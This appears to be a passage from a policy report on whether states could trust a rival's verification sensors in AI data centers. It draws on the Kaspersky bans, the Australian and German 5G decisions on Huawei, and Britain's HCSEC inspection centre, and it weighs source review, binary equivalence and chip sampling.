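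- **Access to data.** Kaspersky said that its staff in Russia saw only aggregated data or data that they could not tie to a person. The bureau answered that managers could change this policy at will and that engineers could get around it by writing a vulnerability into the code. It also noted that the company's own license agreement listed device identifiers and location among the data collected. Kaspersky offered technical and operational safeguards, but the bureau judged that they did not deal with vulnerabilities introduced during design, most of which took place outside the United States.

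- **Sabotage.** Kaspersky pointed to existing safeguards against malicious code reaching users, and offered more. The bureau objected that the company need not send malicious code at all. It could tell Russian hackers which devices ran which vulnerable software, or it could hold back the detection rules that would have protected a chosen target. A check on every update that arrives cannot catch one that the maker never sends.

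The bureau complained that none of the data safeguards was "completely effective". Hardly any security measure could meet that standard, but antivirus customers can switch to a competitor at modest cost, so there was little reason to accept the remaining risk. That reasoning is weaker for a treaty sensor, because refusing every sensor could mean losing the treaty.

The ban ended new sales, and it also ended updates and KSN for existing customers. It exempted threat intelligence, training and consulting that were purely informational. So in both 2017 and 2024, the executive branch objected to Kaspersky products that ran on customers' machines but let the company keep selling advice. Congress made no such distinction for government buyers in Section 1634. Kaspersky began closing its American business on 20 July 2024.

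### Milder answers in Britain and Germany

Britain's advice on Russian antivirus software depended on how sensitive a system's data was. In December 2017 Ciaran Martin, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, wrote to the senior officials of government departments that they should not choose a Russian antivirus company where Russian access to the information would endanger national security. He told them never to use one on systems holding material classified SECRET or above. The centre did not advise the general public to remove Kaspersky software, and it was talking to the company about verifiable ways to keep British data from the Russian state.

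On 15 March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advised all users to replace Kaspersky's antivirus products. Its warning, *Virenschutzsoftware des Herstellers Kaspersky* (2022), cited the software's wide privileges and its permanent, encrypted connection to the maker, which customers cannot inspect. It added that the Russian state could force even a well-meaning company to attack its customers, or hackers could break into the company and use its products without its knowledge.

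The BSI's warning was advisory, so companies could weigh it against their own circumstances. The BSI advised them to replace the software rather than switch it off, since an unprotected computer might be worse. Kaspersky challenged the warning in court and lost twice in urgent proceedings. According to B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI*, the appeal court held that the way antivirus programs work gives them security gaps in the legal sense. That reasoning applies to every maker's antivirus software, so Kaspersky differed from the others in its exposure to the Russian state in wartime.

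After the American ban, the BSI said its warning still stood, but Germany did not plan to ban sales, the technology news site heise reported in *BSI* (2024). In January 2026, Kaspersky's German subsidiary demanded that the agency remove the warning at once. In a later reminder, Kaspersky (2026) complained that the agency had neither removed it nor given reasons.

The British approach shows that a government can accept a product in one place and refuse it in another. But it does little to support putting a rival's device in an AI data center. If a host counts its model weights among its most closely held secrets, even the British rule would keep Russian antivirus software off the machines that store them.

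### Which of these features a sensor needs

A FlexHEG processor, a sealed device that can control an AI chip, would closely resemble Kaspersky's software if used as a treaty sensor. A network tap would resemble it partly, and a power meter hardly at all.

Antivirus software needs deep privileges because it has to stop other programs, whereas most sensors only have to observe. A meter on a building's electricity supply runs no software on the host's computers. A tap could be built to copy traffic without being able to write to the machines, but the inspecting state would then lose the memory test described earlier, in which the tap sends data to the chips to check for hidden work. The tap would still read very sensitive material. A FlexHEG processor that enforces limits cannot be restricted to observing, because it has to exercise control.

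Every sensor has to get some information to the inspecting state. The objection to KSN was that Kaspersky chose what to collect, could change its choice daily, and used a connection that customers could not read. A sensor could instead send reports in a fixed format that the host reads before they leave. The reports would describe the host's own site, so the inspecting state does not need to hide them from the host, but it does need proof that the host has not altered them. The device could provide this by attaching a cryptographic signature, a number computed from the report with a secret key, so that any change would show. A hostile maker might hide a few bits of stolen data in the signature, so the host would want a method that allows only one valid signature for each report.

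A tap's raw logs are too revealing to send abroad. Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues sketch, computers that both sides had secured could check the logs on the host's territory, and only the result would have to leave. The inspecting state would then be unable to study the logs at home with its own experts and tools, and it might miss a kind of cheating that nobody had thought to test for. The host would still have to examine reports that seem harmless, because a list of machines and software versions is the sort of information that the Commerce Department feared Kaspersky would pass to hackers.

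Remote updates are the easiest feature to remove from a simple sensor. Antivirus rules must keep up with new malware, but the way to measure electric power does not change from week to week. A meter could leave the factory with software that nobody can rewrite, and inspectors could replace the whole device if it failed. Permanently fixing the software is harder for taps, because it may have to change when the host installs new chips or changes how they communicate. People will also discover vulnerabilities in any complex device after it is installed.

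The host could insist on examining each repair before it was installed, and on having inspectors install it by hand. That would prevent a surprise update, but the inspecting state would have to rely on a faulty sensor during the examination. If the host learned of the fault first, it could feed the sensor false readings. A host that wanted to cheat could also spend months examining the repair. The inspecting state would need a deadline for the examination, or the right to send people to the site while the sensor was out of service.

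When an antivirus maker withholds new detection rules, its customers lose protection, whereas failing to update a power meter mainly harms the inspecting state that relies on it. If a FlexHEG processor depends on remote renewals, however, the other side could stop the host's chips by withholding the renewals.

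## How close to the sensitive part: Australia's 5G decision and Germany's compromise

The rest of the second premise is that a rival's sensor would sit close to the sensitive part of a data center. It could be dangerous there even if it took no remote updates and sent out nothing that the host had not read. Governments and phone companies have argued about the same problem for years, because many of them let suppliers they distrusted into the outer parts of a network but kept them out of the core. Australia abandoned that arrangement for 5G in 2018, while Germany settled on a version of it in 2024.

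### What separates the core from the access network

When a phone connects, its signal travels by radio to an antenna and then along cables to the core, which checks that the phone belongs to a subscriber before routing its traffic. The antennas are part of the access network, which Australian officials call the edge. The core occupies a few guarded buildings, while the antennas stand on thousands of roofs and masts. Since an antenna handles only the traffic of people nearby, whoever controls one learns little about the rest of the country.

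In *Preserving the Freedom of the Asia Pacific* (2019), Malcolm Turnbull, who was prime minister when Australia made its decision, argued that two technical changes had erased this line. Virtualization replaces dedicated machines with software that can run on many servers. Edge computing puts servers close to users so that responses arrive sooner, as a self-driving car might need. Together they allow the software that identifies subscribers or routes their traffic to run in a cabinet near an antenna.

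In *Government Provides 5G Security Guidance to Australian Carriers* (2018), Scott Morrison and Mitch Fifield, the ministers who announced the policy, expected sensitive functions to move "gradually" outward until the distinction between core and edge disappeared. Simeon Gilding, who had worked on the government's technical review, went further in The Strategist's *5G choices* (2020), arguing that a mature 5G network runs in a single cloud environment with no separation between core and edge, and that operators would save money only if any function could run wherever it was cheapest.

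This was a forecast about how operators would build their networks. The 5G standards still separate the radio network from the core and define the connections between them. Gilding conceded that many networks sold as 5G in 2020 had only added new radios at the edge, though he doubted that customers would pay for that alone.

The best-known reply came from Ian Levy, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whom Huawei's Australian spokesman, Jeremy Mitchell, quoted against Turnbull. Levy argued that an operator that moves core functions outward can move their protections outward too. An operator could also buy the radio from Huawei and the server beside it from another company. The real disagreement was over whether the operator could defend that server from the radio. British officials at the time thought it could, and the Australians had tried to work out how.

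### Australia's attempt to design safeguards

Australia had already used both a full ban and a partial one. In 2012 the Labor government of Julia Gillard kept Huawei out of the National Broadband Network, the country's fixed-line internet project. Turnbull, then in opposition, promised to review that ban, but his side kept it after winning office, according to Peter Hartcher's *Red Zone* (2021), a book on Australia's relations with China. In mobile networks, operators could use high-risk vendors as long as their equipment stayed at the edge of the network.

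For 5G, Turnbull wanted to keep every supplier available if he could. He asked the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the electronic spy agency, to show him why the risk could not be managed. The work took eight or nine months. ASD had people who normally break into foreign networks act as a hostile state with a 5G vendor working for it. According to The Japan Times' *Hobbling Huawei* (2019), the agency's hackers ran such a war game in early 2018, and the damage they could do alarmed Australia's leaders.

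*Red Zone* reports that the team listed more than 300 risks in a spreadsheet, each of which would need a countermeasure. Under these countermeasures, Australia would have sole access to the source code and full access to the hardware designs, and updates would be carried out only on Australian soil. Few buyers have ever asked so much of a supplier, but a cautious host might make similar demands of the maker of a treaty sensor.

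ASD still concluded that these measures would fail. A senior intelligence official told Hartcher that the problem was control of the design. An outsider has to take a product apart to find a hidden function, but a government with power over the vendor can ask its engineers to build one in, triggered by what the official called a "secret handshake". He thought the vendor's ordinary engineering commands might be enough, since its engineers know which ones turn things off.

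Gilding gave other reasons. As with Kaspersky's software, an update could replace the code that inspectors had read. Even cleared staff watching the vendor's technicians would struggle to spot a skilled agency's malware, especially during an outage with customers complaining. His team also asked what it could do with powers like those in China's intelligence law, and concluded that nobody would notice, that it could deny everything, and that by then the victim would have spent too much on the equipment to remove it.

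Two months after the decision, Mike Burgess, who headed ASD, made the advice public in *Director-General ASD speech to ASPI National Security Dinner* (2018). He said he had recommended excluding high-risk vendors "from the entirety of evolving 5G networks", because a threat anywhere in such a network would threaten all of it.

The cabinet's National Security Committee agreed to the ban on 14 August 2018, and ministers announced it nine days later. They based it on their interpretation of a law, about to take effect, that requires carriers to protect their networks from unauthorized access and interference. In their interpretation, a carrier that used a vendor likely to be under a foreign government's direction might fail in that duty. The law also lets the government issue directions to carriers if it has serious security concerns that it cannot address in other ways.

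Turnbull also faced political pressure. Peter Dutton, then home affairs minister, says he thought the prime minister was leaning toward safeguards and told him in June that admitting Huawei was a "red line". Turnbull's diary describes the same conversation without any red line or threat to resign.

The accounts of Burgess, Gilding, Turnbull and Hartcher's source agree closely, but they all come from people who took part in the decision. The spreadsheet is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether all 300 risks were serious or whether a few defeated the whole plan. The general reasoning is easier to check. It doesn't depend on anything specific to Huawei's products, so it would apply to any complex device that a rival designs and keeps maintaining.

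Huawei's Australian lawyers, Xenophon and Davis (2020), objected in *Turnbull's memoir reveals there was no "smoking gun" to justify banning Huawei* that the ban would bring in Nokia and Ericsson equipment from Chinese factories partly owned by the Chinese state. They preferred strict oversight of all suppliers. Hartcher's official, however, considered equipment that Nokia designs in Finland and assembles in China less risky than equipment that a Chinese company designs, because the designer knows where a hidden function would go. By this reasoning, the factory is a smaller risk than the designer, but still a risk. This suggests that a state hosting a treaty sensor should care more about who designs it than about who assembles it.

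### A supplier that can switch the network off

In March 2019, Burgess said that the ban had more to do with the fear that a foreign government would shut down vital infrastructure than with spying, which dominated public discussion of Huawei (Panichi, 2019, *Huawei, ZTE ban linked to 5G infrastructure networks, not espionage*). Hartcher's official complained that commentators, including some American ones, kept talking about intercepted phone calls, which were already a problem with 3G and 4G. He worried about sewage pumps, drinking water and public transport, which might come to depend on machines communicating over 5G.

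Encryption can make it very hard for a spy to get data out of a network and read it, but it does nothing to stop a supplier from turning the equipment off. Gilding was therefore only moderately worried about exposed data. He was more concerned about availability, meaning whether people can still communicate, because anyone with access to the radio network can cut off communication. He added that this was already true of 4G.

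If, as his remark suggests, a hostile vendor could always have silenced the antennas, keeping it out of the core never protected Australia from a shutdown. The reason to fear a shutdown is then that a country would rely on 5G for much more than phone calls, not that 5G blurs the line between core and edge. So a government could reject the forecast about 5G architecture entirely and still agree with Australia about sabotage.

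Turnbull writes in his memoir that the government did not believe Huawei was interfering with Australian networks at the time. In a passage that appears in Kingsmen International Group's *Huawei hits back at Turnbull's 'inappropriate' cyber attack claims* (2020), he describes the ban as a precaution and says officials had found a loaded gun rather than a smoking one. In his London speech he said that a state may need decades to build a capability, but its intentions "can change in a heartbeat". He also quoted ASD's view that an enemy with lasting access to a network's staff, hardware or software needs only to decide to act.

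A shutdown seems unlikely because a vendor that switched off one customer would probably lose most of the others, and Beijing could expect retaliation. But those consequences would deter China least in a war, when Australia would most need its networks. China might also gain something from threatening a shutdown without carrying it out.

Huawei also objected to the cost. A report it commissioned from Oxford Economics estimated that exclusion would cost Australia up to A$12 billion in lost output by 2035. Gilding replied that the estimate compared equipment prices but left out the cost of managing a risky vendor, possible price rises after competitors had gone, and American measures that might cut off Huawei's parts. He knew of no independent estimate, so the cost remains uncertain. But Australia had the advantage of deciding before its operators had built most of their 5G networks.

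### Germany's two dates

Germany acted later. The consultancy Strand Consult estimated in 2022 that Huawei had supplied 59% of the country's 5G radio equipment. In September 2023 the interior ministry proposed capping Chinese equipment at a quarter of the operators' access and transport networks by October 2026. (The transport network carries traffic between the masts and the core.) Operators objected to the cost and the risk of disruption, and the government did not adopt the cap.

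On 11 July 2024 the ministry announced contracts with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica Deutschland that set two deadlines for Huawei and ZTE:

- By the end of 2026, the operators must remove the two companies' critical components from their 5G cores.
- By the end of 2029, they must replace the critical functions of the two companies' management systems in the 5G access and transport networks.

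The second deadline applies to management systems, the software with which an operator configures its antennas, watches for faults, distributes updates and takes sites out of service. Huawei's antennas and radios may stay after 2029, although news reports sometimes described the deadline as the removal of Huawei from the access network. Germany judged the management system to be the most dangerous part of the access network because somebody could use it to disable thousands of sites at once.

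The end-of-2026 deadline is less than three months away. It requires little change from the operators, because they had bought their 5G cores mostly from European and American suppliers. The German government has hardened its position since 2024. In November 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that he would not allow Chinese components in the future 6G network, and the Bundestag passed a cybersecurity law that strengthened the interior ministry's power to prohibit equipment from suppliers it distrusts. Neither step by itself changed the deadlines set in 2024, though proposed EU-wide rules might supersede them.

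The case for a partial ban is practical. Replacing tens of thousands of antennas is slow and expensive, and it takes engineers away from extending coverage and fixing other weaknesses. The core comes first because a fault there affects every subscriber. If several vendors supply the antennas, losing one vendor's sites would leave the others working. Britain used similar reasoning in January 2020, when it barred Huawei from the core and limited it to 35% of the access network.

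Gilding objected that setting such a cap means admitting the risk it is supposed to manage, and he asked which part of their networks the supporters of diversity were willing to expose. If the 59% estimate is right, Germany has left a large part of its networks exposed. The remaining radios will still run the manufacturer's internal software and need its updates, and the new management software has to control them through connections the manufacturer helped to design. A command hidden in a radio could bypass the management software altogether. Germany's compromise therefore makes a mass shutdown harder to organize, but gives little protection against a vendor that prepared for one when it designed the radio.

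### From phone masts to server racks

An AI data center is in one way like the 5G network that worried Australia. During training, the model's weights are spread across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so guards can't protect the weights by closing off one room. The building's electricity supply, however, stays separate from the computing no matter how engineers arrange their software.

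The table lists four sensors in order of distance from the chips, farthest first, and shows how the two countries' reasoning would apply to each. Neither government has ruled on such devices.

| Sensor | Could it read secrets? | Could it halt work? | Australian reasoning | German reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter on the building's supply | Only total power use over time | The whole site, if it contains a switch; otherwise no | Accept without a switch | Accept if the rival cannot operate a switch |
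| Camera in the hall | Layout, staff, any screens in view | Not if it has its own cables and power | Accept if isolated from the host's network | Accept |
| Sensor on a rack | Perhaps the type of work; more if it records emissions | That rack, if the current runs through it; many racks if all the sensors act together | Refuse if the current runs through it; otherwise doubtful | Accept if the rival cannot control it remotely |
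| Tap on the links between AI chips | Code, training data, parts of the weights | Yes, if the traffic passes through it | Refuse | Refuse |

The ability to read secrets rises steadily from the top of the table to the bottom, but the ability to halt work does not. For example, a meter with a built-in disconnect switch, like those in many homes, is the farthest from the chips but could cut the building's power. The alternative is a clamp, a coil that fits around a cable and senses the current without touching the conductor. An enemy who designed the coil would gain almost nothing, because a hidden command would have nothing to switch off. Something could still be hidden in the electronics that record the reading, so the host would want to keep them off its own network.

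The risk from the camera similarly depends on how it is connected. With its own wiring, it can watch but not interfere. If it is plugged into the host's network, it becomes a rival's computer inside the building, and Australia's objection to a foreign radio beside a sensitive server applies almost unchanged. Pointing the camera at doors and sealed cabinets would keep screens out of view but would not remove that problem.

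The two countries would most likely disagree about the rack sensor. A training run usually needs all its chips at once, so one dead rack can stop the whole run. Hardware fails often, and engineers restart from a saved copy without the broken machines. The German approach would tolerate the loss of one rack and try to prevent the loss of many at once by making sure that no remote command could reach all the sensors. An Australian official would point out that a timer built into each sensor could cause the same failure without a command. Using clamps would remove most of that objection, but a sensor that records electromagnetic emissions raises a separate objection, since researchers have recovered encryption keys from the emissions of chips at close range.

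The Australian and German approaches agree at the tap, the point where a sensor would copy data from a link. On fiber-optic links, a passive splitter can copy the light without being able to stop it, which would prevent sabotage if the splitter also had no way to send light back. The secrets would still be exposed, and splitters don't work on copper, which many of the shortest links between chips use.

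Germany's solution would also need changes to work in a treaty. German operators take control of the management software because they want the antennas to serve them. A host that controlled a treaty sensor's settings could make the sensor report anything, so the inspecting state would refuse that arrangement. Permanently fixed software would avoid this dispute for a clamp, though probably not for a tap.

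## What inspecting Huawei's equipment achieved in Britain

The third premise is that inspecting a rival's equipment would not remove the danger it poses. Australian officials reached that view after designing safeguards on paper. Britain ran such safeguards for more than ten years, in the longest public trial of inspecting equipment from a distrusted state.

### A laboratory that Huawei owned

In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Its engineers examined the Huawei products that British phone and broadband companies used, and could read the products' source code. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but every permanent member of staff needed Developed Vetting, the highest routine British security clearance. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which usually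 took about six months. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had the final say over which products the centre examined, and later passed this role to its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

In early 2014 the government added an Oversight Board to check that the centre was competent and independent. Ciaran Martin, who became head of the NCSC, chaired it until 2020. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, government departments and phone companies. The board aimed for consensus, but GCHQ could make the decision if members disagreed, according to the terms of reference in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*.

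Because Huawei owned the centre that examined its equipment, the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was influencing the centre's budget, hiring, plans or reports. The auditors found mostly small lapses. In 2019, for example, three reports reached Huawei before the NCSC and the phone companies saw them, though all three described low-impact problems, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). Huawei was also late with 5 of 30 hardware deliveries and 3 of 27 software deliveries. The auditors did not judge the technical work, which the NCSC reviewed separately. The board's annual reports are better evidence of the centre's independence, because the Huawei executives on the board agreed to harsh criticism of their own company's engineering.

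The vetting kept the centre small. It received 359 applications between April and December 2015, and nine people accepted jobs, one of whom then withdrew, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016). At the end of 2019 it had 39 staff. That year they completed 42 product evaluations, each of which tests a single product, and four "solution evaluations", which test products together as an operator deploys them. They also wrote special reports, mostly on whether Huawei had fixed earlier problems. The number of these is uncertain because the board gave a total of eight but listed eleven: two on software quality, four on a security issue and five on binary equivalence.

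When the centre found a flaw, it normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If the flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, Huawei could receive the full details later, as happened in 2019, so that Britain had time to protect its networks.

### Matching the source code to the running software

Reading source code is useful only if the equipment runs what the examiners read. Programmers write source code in a language that people can understand, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the device executes. The compiler works within a build environment, which includes its own version and settings, other tools, libraries of ready-made code and the computer it runs on. Let $S$ be the source code that the examiners read, $E$ the build environment and $B$ the binary on the device. Binary equivalence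 then means

$$\text{build}(S, E) = B.$$

The examiners check this as visitors to Kaspersky's transparency centers do, by compiling the code themselves and comparing the results.

The same source code often produces different binaries. Some compilers write the date or folder names into the binary. Others handle files in whatever order the computer lists them, or optimize the code differently depending on the machine's settings. Most of these differences are harmless, but an examiner who sees thousands of them can't easily tell whether one conceals an extra function.

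Reproducible builds solve this by holding constant everything that could vary. The developers record the exact version of every tool, start from a clean machine, process the files in a set order and replace the date with a fixed value. Anyone with the same source code and build environment should get the same binary, bit for bit. The British accepted a slightly looser standard, which allowed differences between the two binaries if Huawei could easily explain them.

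HCSEC first tried to match Huawei's binaries in 2011. It failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised the full code and its build environments, and it appears to have sent full code since 2017. The centre then matched one broadband product, but no British operator could use that version because it depended on other software that their networks did not have.

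In 2018 the centre worked on three more products without finishing any of them, and the board asked it to find out why the task was so hard. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the cause was how Huawei built its software. Huawei's build machines still held leftovers from earlier jobs, some of its compilers gave different results from the same input, and components with the same version number contained different code. The centre had told Huawei about many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei had rejected its findings.

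By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight product builds, and the HCSEC Oversight Board gave the same number for 2020. Huawei committed to providing binary equivalence for every official release sold to British carriers from December 2020. But the board noted in 2020 that Huawei still achieved equivalence through a special project for Britain rather than its normal process, so the NCSC doubted that it would last. The workload also kept growing, because Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station and each version needed its own analysis.

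Even a perfect match shows only that the binary came from the source code, not that the code is any good, as the board pointed out. If someone has altered the compiler to insert a hidden function, examiners who use the maker's copy will reproduce the tampering exactly. They would have to examine the compiler as well, or get another from a source they trust.

### From "sufficiently mitigated" to limited assurance

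In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that any risks from Huawei's role in critical networks "have been sufficiently mitigated". It knew that Huawei's code fell short of good industry practice but saw improvement. In 2018 the board lowered its verdict to limited assurance, which it repeated in 2019 and 2020.

| Year examined | Staff | Product evaluations | Board's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
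| 2015 | 30 | 10 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2018 | 38 | 39 | Only limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 | 42 | Only limited assurance |
| 2020 | 39 | 24 | No overall improvement in engineering quality |

The centre that inspected Huawei's equipment reported many more vulnerabilities in 2019 than in 2018. The rise probably came more from better inspection than from worse products, since the NCSC attributed it to the centre's growing skill and a few badly written components.

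For example, it compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station. The earlier version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, along with 304 partial copies. Whenever researchers discover a flaw in OpenSSL, someone has to find and repair every affected copy. The later version had only six complete copies, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006.

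The centre also looked at how the software copied data in memory. Safe copying functions check that the data will fit into the space set aside for it. Unsafe ones do not, and an attacker can exploit them to overwrite other parts of the memory. On one circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, about 11% of the direct calls to one family of copying functions were to unsafe versions. In some places a line of code redefined a function with "SAFE" in its name so that it called the unsafe version, and a reader who missed that line would have thought the code was safe. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice rather than fixing it. If programmers can mislead a reviewer this way just to satisfy a company rule, an intelligence agency could presumably do it better.

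In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and the operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action" to protect their networks. Huawei fixed the flaws on time, but its fix added a command that could switch off other protective checks. In 2018 Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering. The NCSC saw no detailed plan for the money, and a product that had already been through the improvement program still had significant vulnerabilities.

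The HCSEC Oversight Board's last verdict in the table was more hopeful than it looks. During 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported and, despite the pandemic, worked with the operators to deal with many of the circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system. But the Oversight Board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering. The NCSC expected to give better assurance under a new telecoms security law, which would set requirements for all suppliers and give ministers powers over particular ones.

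### Why bad engineering was enough

The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and wrote in both 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. This judgment covers only the flaws that the centre found, so it does not rule out others that were planted. But it came from the best-informed examiners outside Huawei, and it supports the company's claim that nobody has publicly proved a state-ordered backdoor.

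The finding did not restore assurance, because attackers can exploit accidental flaws too. The NCSC thought that someone who knew of the vulnerabilities and could reach the equipment might stop part of a network working, read users' traffic or change the settings. China's intelligence services, or any other country's, would not need Huawei to plant anything if they could find its mistakes first.

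If a company builds its software carefully, examiners who approve one version learn something about the next. Huawei's methods varied between teams and releases, so examiners could infer little about one team's work or one release from a good result in another. The HCSEC Oversight Board warned that a single good build would give no confidence in a product's long-term security. The limited assurance it did offer depended on knowing the defects in the equipment already in Britain fairly well, and on the operators, most of whom had designed their networks so that outsiders could not easily reach the vulnerable equipment. As far as the NCSC knew, the flaws reported for 2019 had not been exploited in Britain.

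The British reports can't show whether Huawei's software was worse than Nokia's or Ericsson's, because Britain had no such centre for those companies. Their software might also look bad after years of hostile inspection. But the NCSC was measuring Huawei against ordinary good practice, and the centre found that Huawei did not follow its own secure coding rules either.

The NCSC saw the discoveries as a sign that the system was working, with some reason, since the centre found hundreds of flaws a year and Huawei repaired many of them. Inspection therefore helped reduce the risk, but as it found more flaws, the board felt able to give less assurance.

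### The two British decisions of 2020

On 28 January 2020 the government decided to keep Huawei in Britain's networks but restrict its role. Besides the core ban and the 35% cap, the restrictions kept the company out of sites important to national security. The NCSC also advised operators to use a high-risk vendor only if the NCSC had designed and was overseeing a plan to manage that vendor's risks. It had agreed such a plan only with Huawei, and HCSEC was central to it. So two years after the board downgraded its assessment, the government still thought that inspection and limits together were enough.

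American sanctions disrupted this arrangement. In May 2019 the United States placed Huawei on its Entity List, which restricted the company's access to American technology. Foreign-made goods were generally exempt if American technology made up no more than 25% of them. Huawei had stockpiled parts, and it replaced many American chips with designs from its subsidiary HiSilicon. HCSEC began examining the modified products in late 2019, and the NCSC considered the extra work manageable.

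On 15 May 2020 the United States closed this route with a new rule. Manufacturers anywhere in the world now needed an American licence to supply Huawei with chips that Huawei had designed, if they made the chips with equipment based on controlled American technology. Nearly all advanced chip production relies on such technology.

HCSEC, the inspection centre, belonged to Huawei's British company, which was on the US Entity List, so Huawei might no longer be able to send it equipment, designs or binaries. The NCSC considered its whole strategy for Huawei "not viable" while this lasted. Huawei and the NCSC solved the problem in November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company that was not on the list.

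Future products were a harder problem. Huawei could redesign its equipment around general-purpose chips from other companies, but the NCSC did not trust its engineers to do so safely. Huawei could also try to make chips without American tools, which the NCSC said would normally take decades. If Huawei succeeded quickly, its chips would come from new and untested design software and factory equipment. HCSEC would have to examine those tools too, but a shortage of qualified people made it hard to expand. The NCSC thought that even with enough staff, it might be impossible to gain confidence in the result.

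On 14 July 2020 the government therefore announced its ban on buying new Huawei 5G equipment and the 2027 deadline for removing the rest. It expected the decision to delay the 5G rollout by up to two years, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*. Some lawmakers worried that operators would stockpile the equipment, and the government also told operators to stop installing it from September 2021, according to IET's *Operators must stop installing Huawei 5G kit from next September*.

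The NCSC's official reason was a loss of the ability to inspect, and it did not claim to have found a backdoor. That reason supports the ban on new purchases better than removal, since the NCSC was still willing to cover 5G equipment that Huawei had made before the new rule. It also warned that rapidly removing all Huawei equipment from fixed and mobile networks would create far greater risks than keeping it. Removing it only from 5G over seven years is a milder step, and operators would have needed replacements eventually if Huawei could not supply upgrades. But IET reported diplomatic pressure from Britain's intelligence allies, so the technical reason may not have been the only one.

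The government made an exception for fibre broadband. Nokia was the only established alternative supplier, and the NCSC thought that depending on one company would be more dangerous than keeping Huawei for a short transition. The NCSC said it would have recommended excluding Huawei from new fibre equipment too in almost any other circumstances. Britain was weighing the risks of using a suspect supplier against the risks of doing without it, and a state hosting a treaty sensor would have to do the same.

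Removal has been slow. ITPro's *Vodafone, BT* reported that Vodafone wanted at least five years and BT thought it might need seven, and that BT's chief technology officer warned of blackouts if it had only three. When the UK government made the deadlines legally binding in October 2022, it moved the deadline for the core network from January to December 2023 because a few operators might otherwise have had outages. BT missed the new deadline too, which exposed it to fines of up to 10% of its revenue or £100,000 a day, according to ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024). Data Center Dynamics' *BT edges closer to Huawei removal from core network* reported BT's statement that it had removed 99% of the equipment and that the rest did not carry traffic. BT told TechRadar, in *BT reportedly misses deadline to ditch Huawei kit*, that it was still on target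 for 2027 in the access network.

The final deadline is now less than 15 months away. In January 2026, *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) cited a connectivity specialist who thought the work had taken longer than expected and had held back London's 5G. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, collects information on progress but reports it to ministers. When asked whether the four big mobile companies had met each deadline, Ofcom replied that it held no list of breaches (*Freedom of Information request*, Ofcom, 2026). Outsiders therefore have little official information on how much Huawei equipment remains.

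### How much easier a sensor would be to inspect

The British trial supports the third premise for large products that change often. A simple treaty sensor would avoid many of HCSEC's difficulties.

A base station's software runs to millions of lines of code, whereas a power meter might need a few thousand. A team of 39 that evaluated 42 products in a year could spend the year on one sensor and read every line several times. The sensor's designers could leave out most of the outside components that caused trouble in Huawei's software. In such a short program, it would also be harder to hide a line that made an unsafe function look safe, although a skilled programmer could still hide a flaw.

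Both governments could freeze the sensor's design. They could agree on one compiler and build environment, compile the code separately and compare the results before anyone made any devices. There would be no monthly releases to check and no need for five versions for four customers. They could also make all the units and spares at the start, so that later sanctions or shortages would not force a redesign like the one that undermined Britain's confidence in Huawei. This would be easy for a few meters on a building's power supply, but much harder if the treaty required a device for every chip.

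A host would also be in a better position than Britain was, because it could refuse to install a sensor until its own engineers had matched the binary to the source code. Britain examined equipment that its operators were already using, so it had to keep working with Huawei while it waited for complete code and proper repairs.

These advantages shrink as the device becomes more capable. A network tap that keeps up with the traffic between AI chips would need specialized hardware and much more code, and a FlexHEG processor would be even harder to examine.

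### What source code review cannot see

Someone who distrusts the maker can accept all this and still object that the danger may lie in the chip. Source code review and binary equivalence show which instructions the device receives, but not whether the chip carries them out and does nothing else. A maker could add a small circuit that stays inactive until it receives a particular signal, then copies data or stops the device. The source code would be clean, the binaries would match, and ordinary tests would almost certainly not include the signal.

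HCSEC had begun to face this problem before Britain's ban. When Huawei replaced American components in 2019, the centre expected to need more people and better equipment for analyzing hardware to keep the same level of confidence. In 2020 the NCSC had a further concern about untested chipmaking tools, because the software that engineers use to design a chip could introduce a fault or a hidden function.

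The host could inspect the chip's design files, but it would still have to show that the factory had followed them. The most thorough check is to strip a chip down layer by layer and photograph its circuits under a microscope. That destroys the chip, so the host can never do it to the one it installs. It would have to take apart a random sample and trust the rest. If the host receives $N$ devices, of which $k$ are altered, and destroys $n$ at random, the chance that it misses every altered one is

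$$\frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

If ten of 100 devices are altered and inspectors destroy 20 chosen at random, the chance that they miss every altered device is about 10%. If only one is altered, the chance rises to 80%. A maker would run a large risk of exposure if it needed many altered devices to do serious damage, but not if it needed only one. Random sampling protects a host better against the mass shutdown that worried Australia than against one spy device in the right place, unless the host also chooses at random where each device goes.

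The harm a hidden circuit could do depends on what the device can reach. In a clamp-on meter kept off the host's network, it could do little except falsify readings. If the device were a tap, the host could not be sure that it did only what its source code described, so the host would have to prevent it from sending anything out unseen.

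## From named companies to whole classes of foreign equipment

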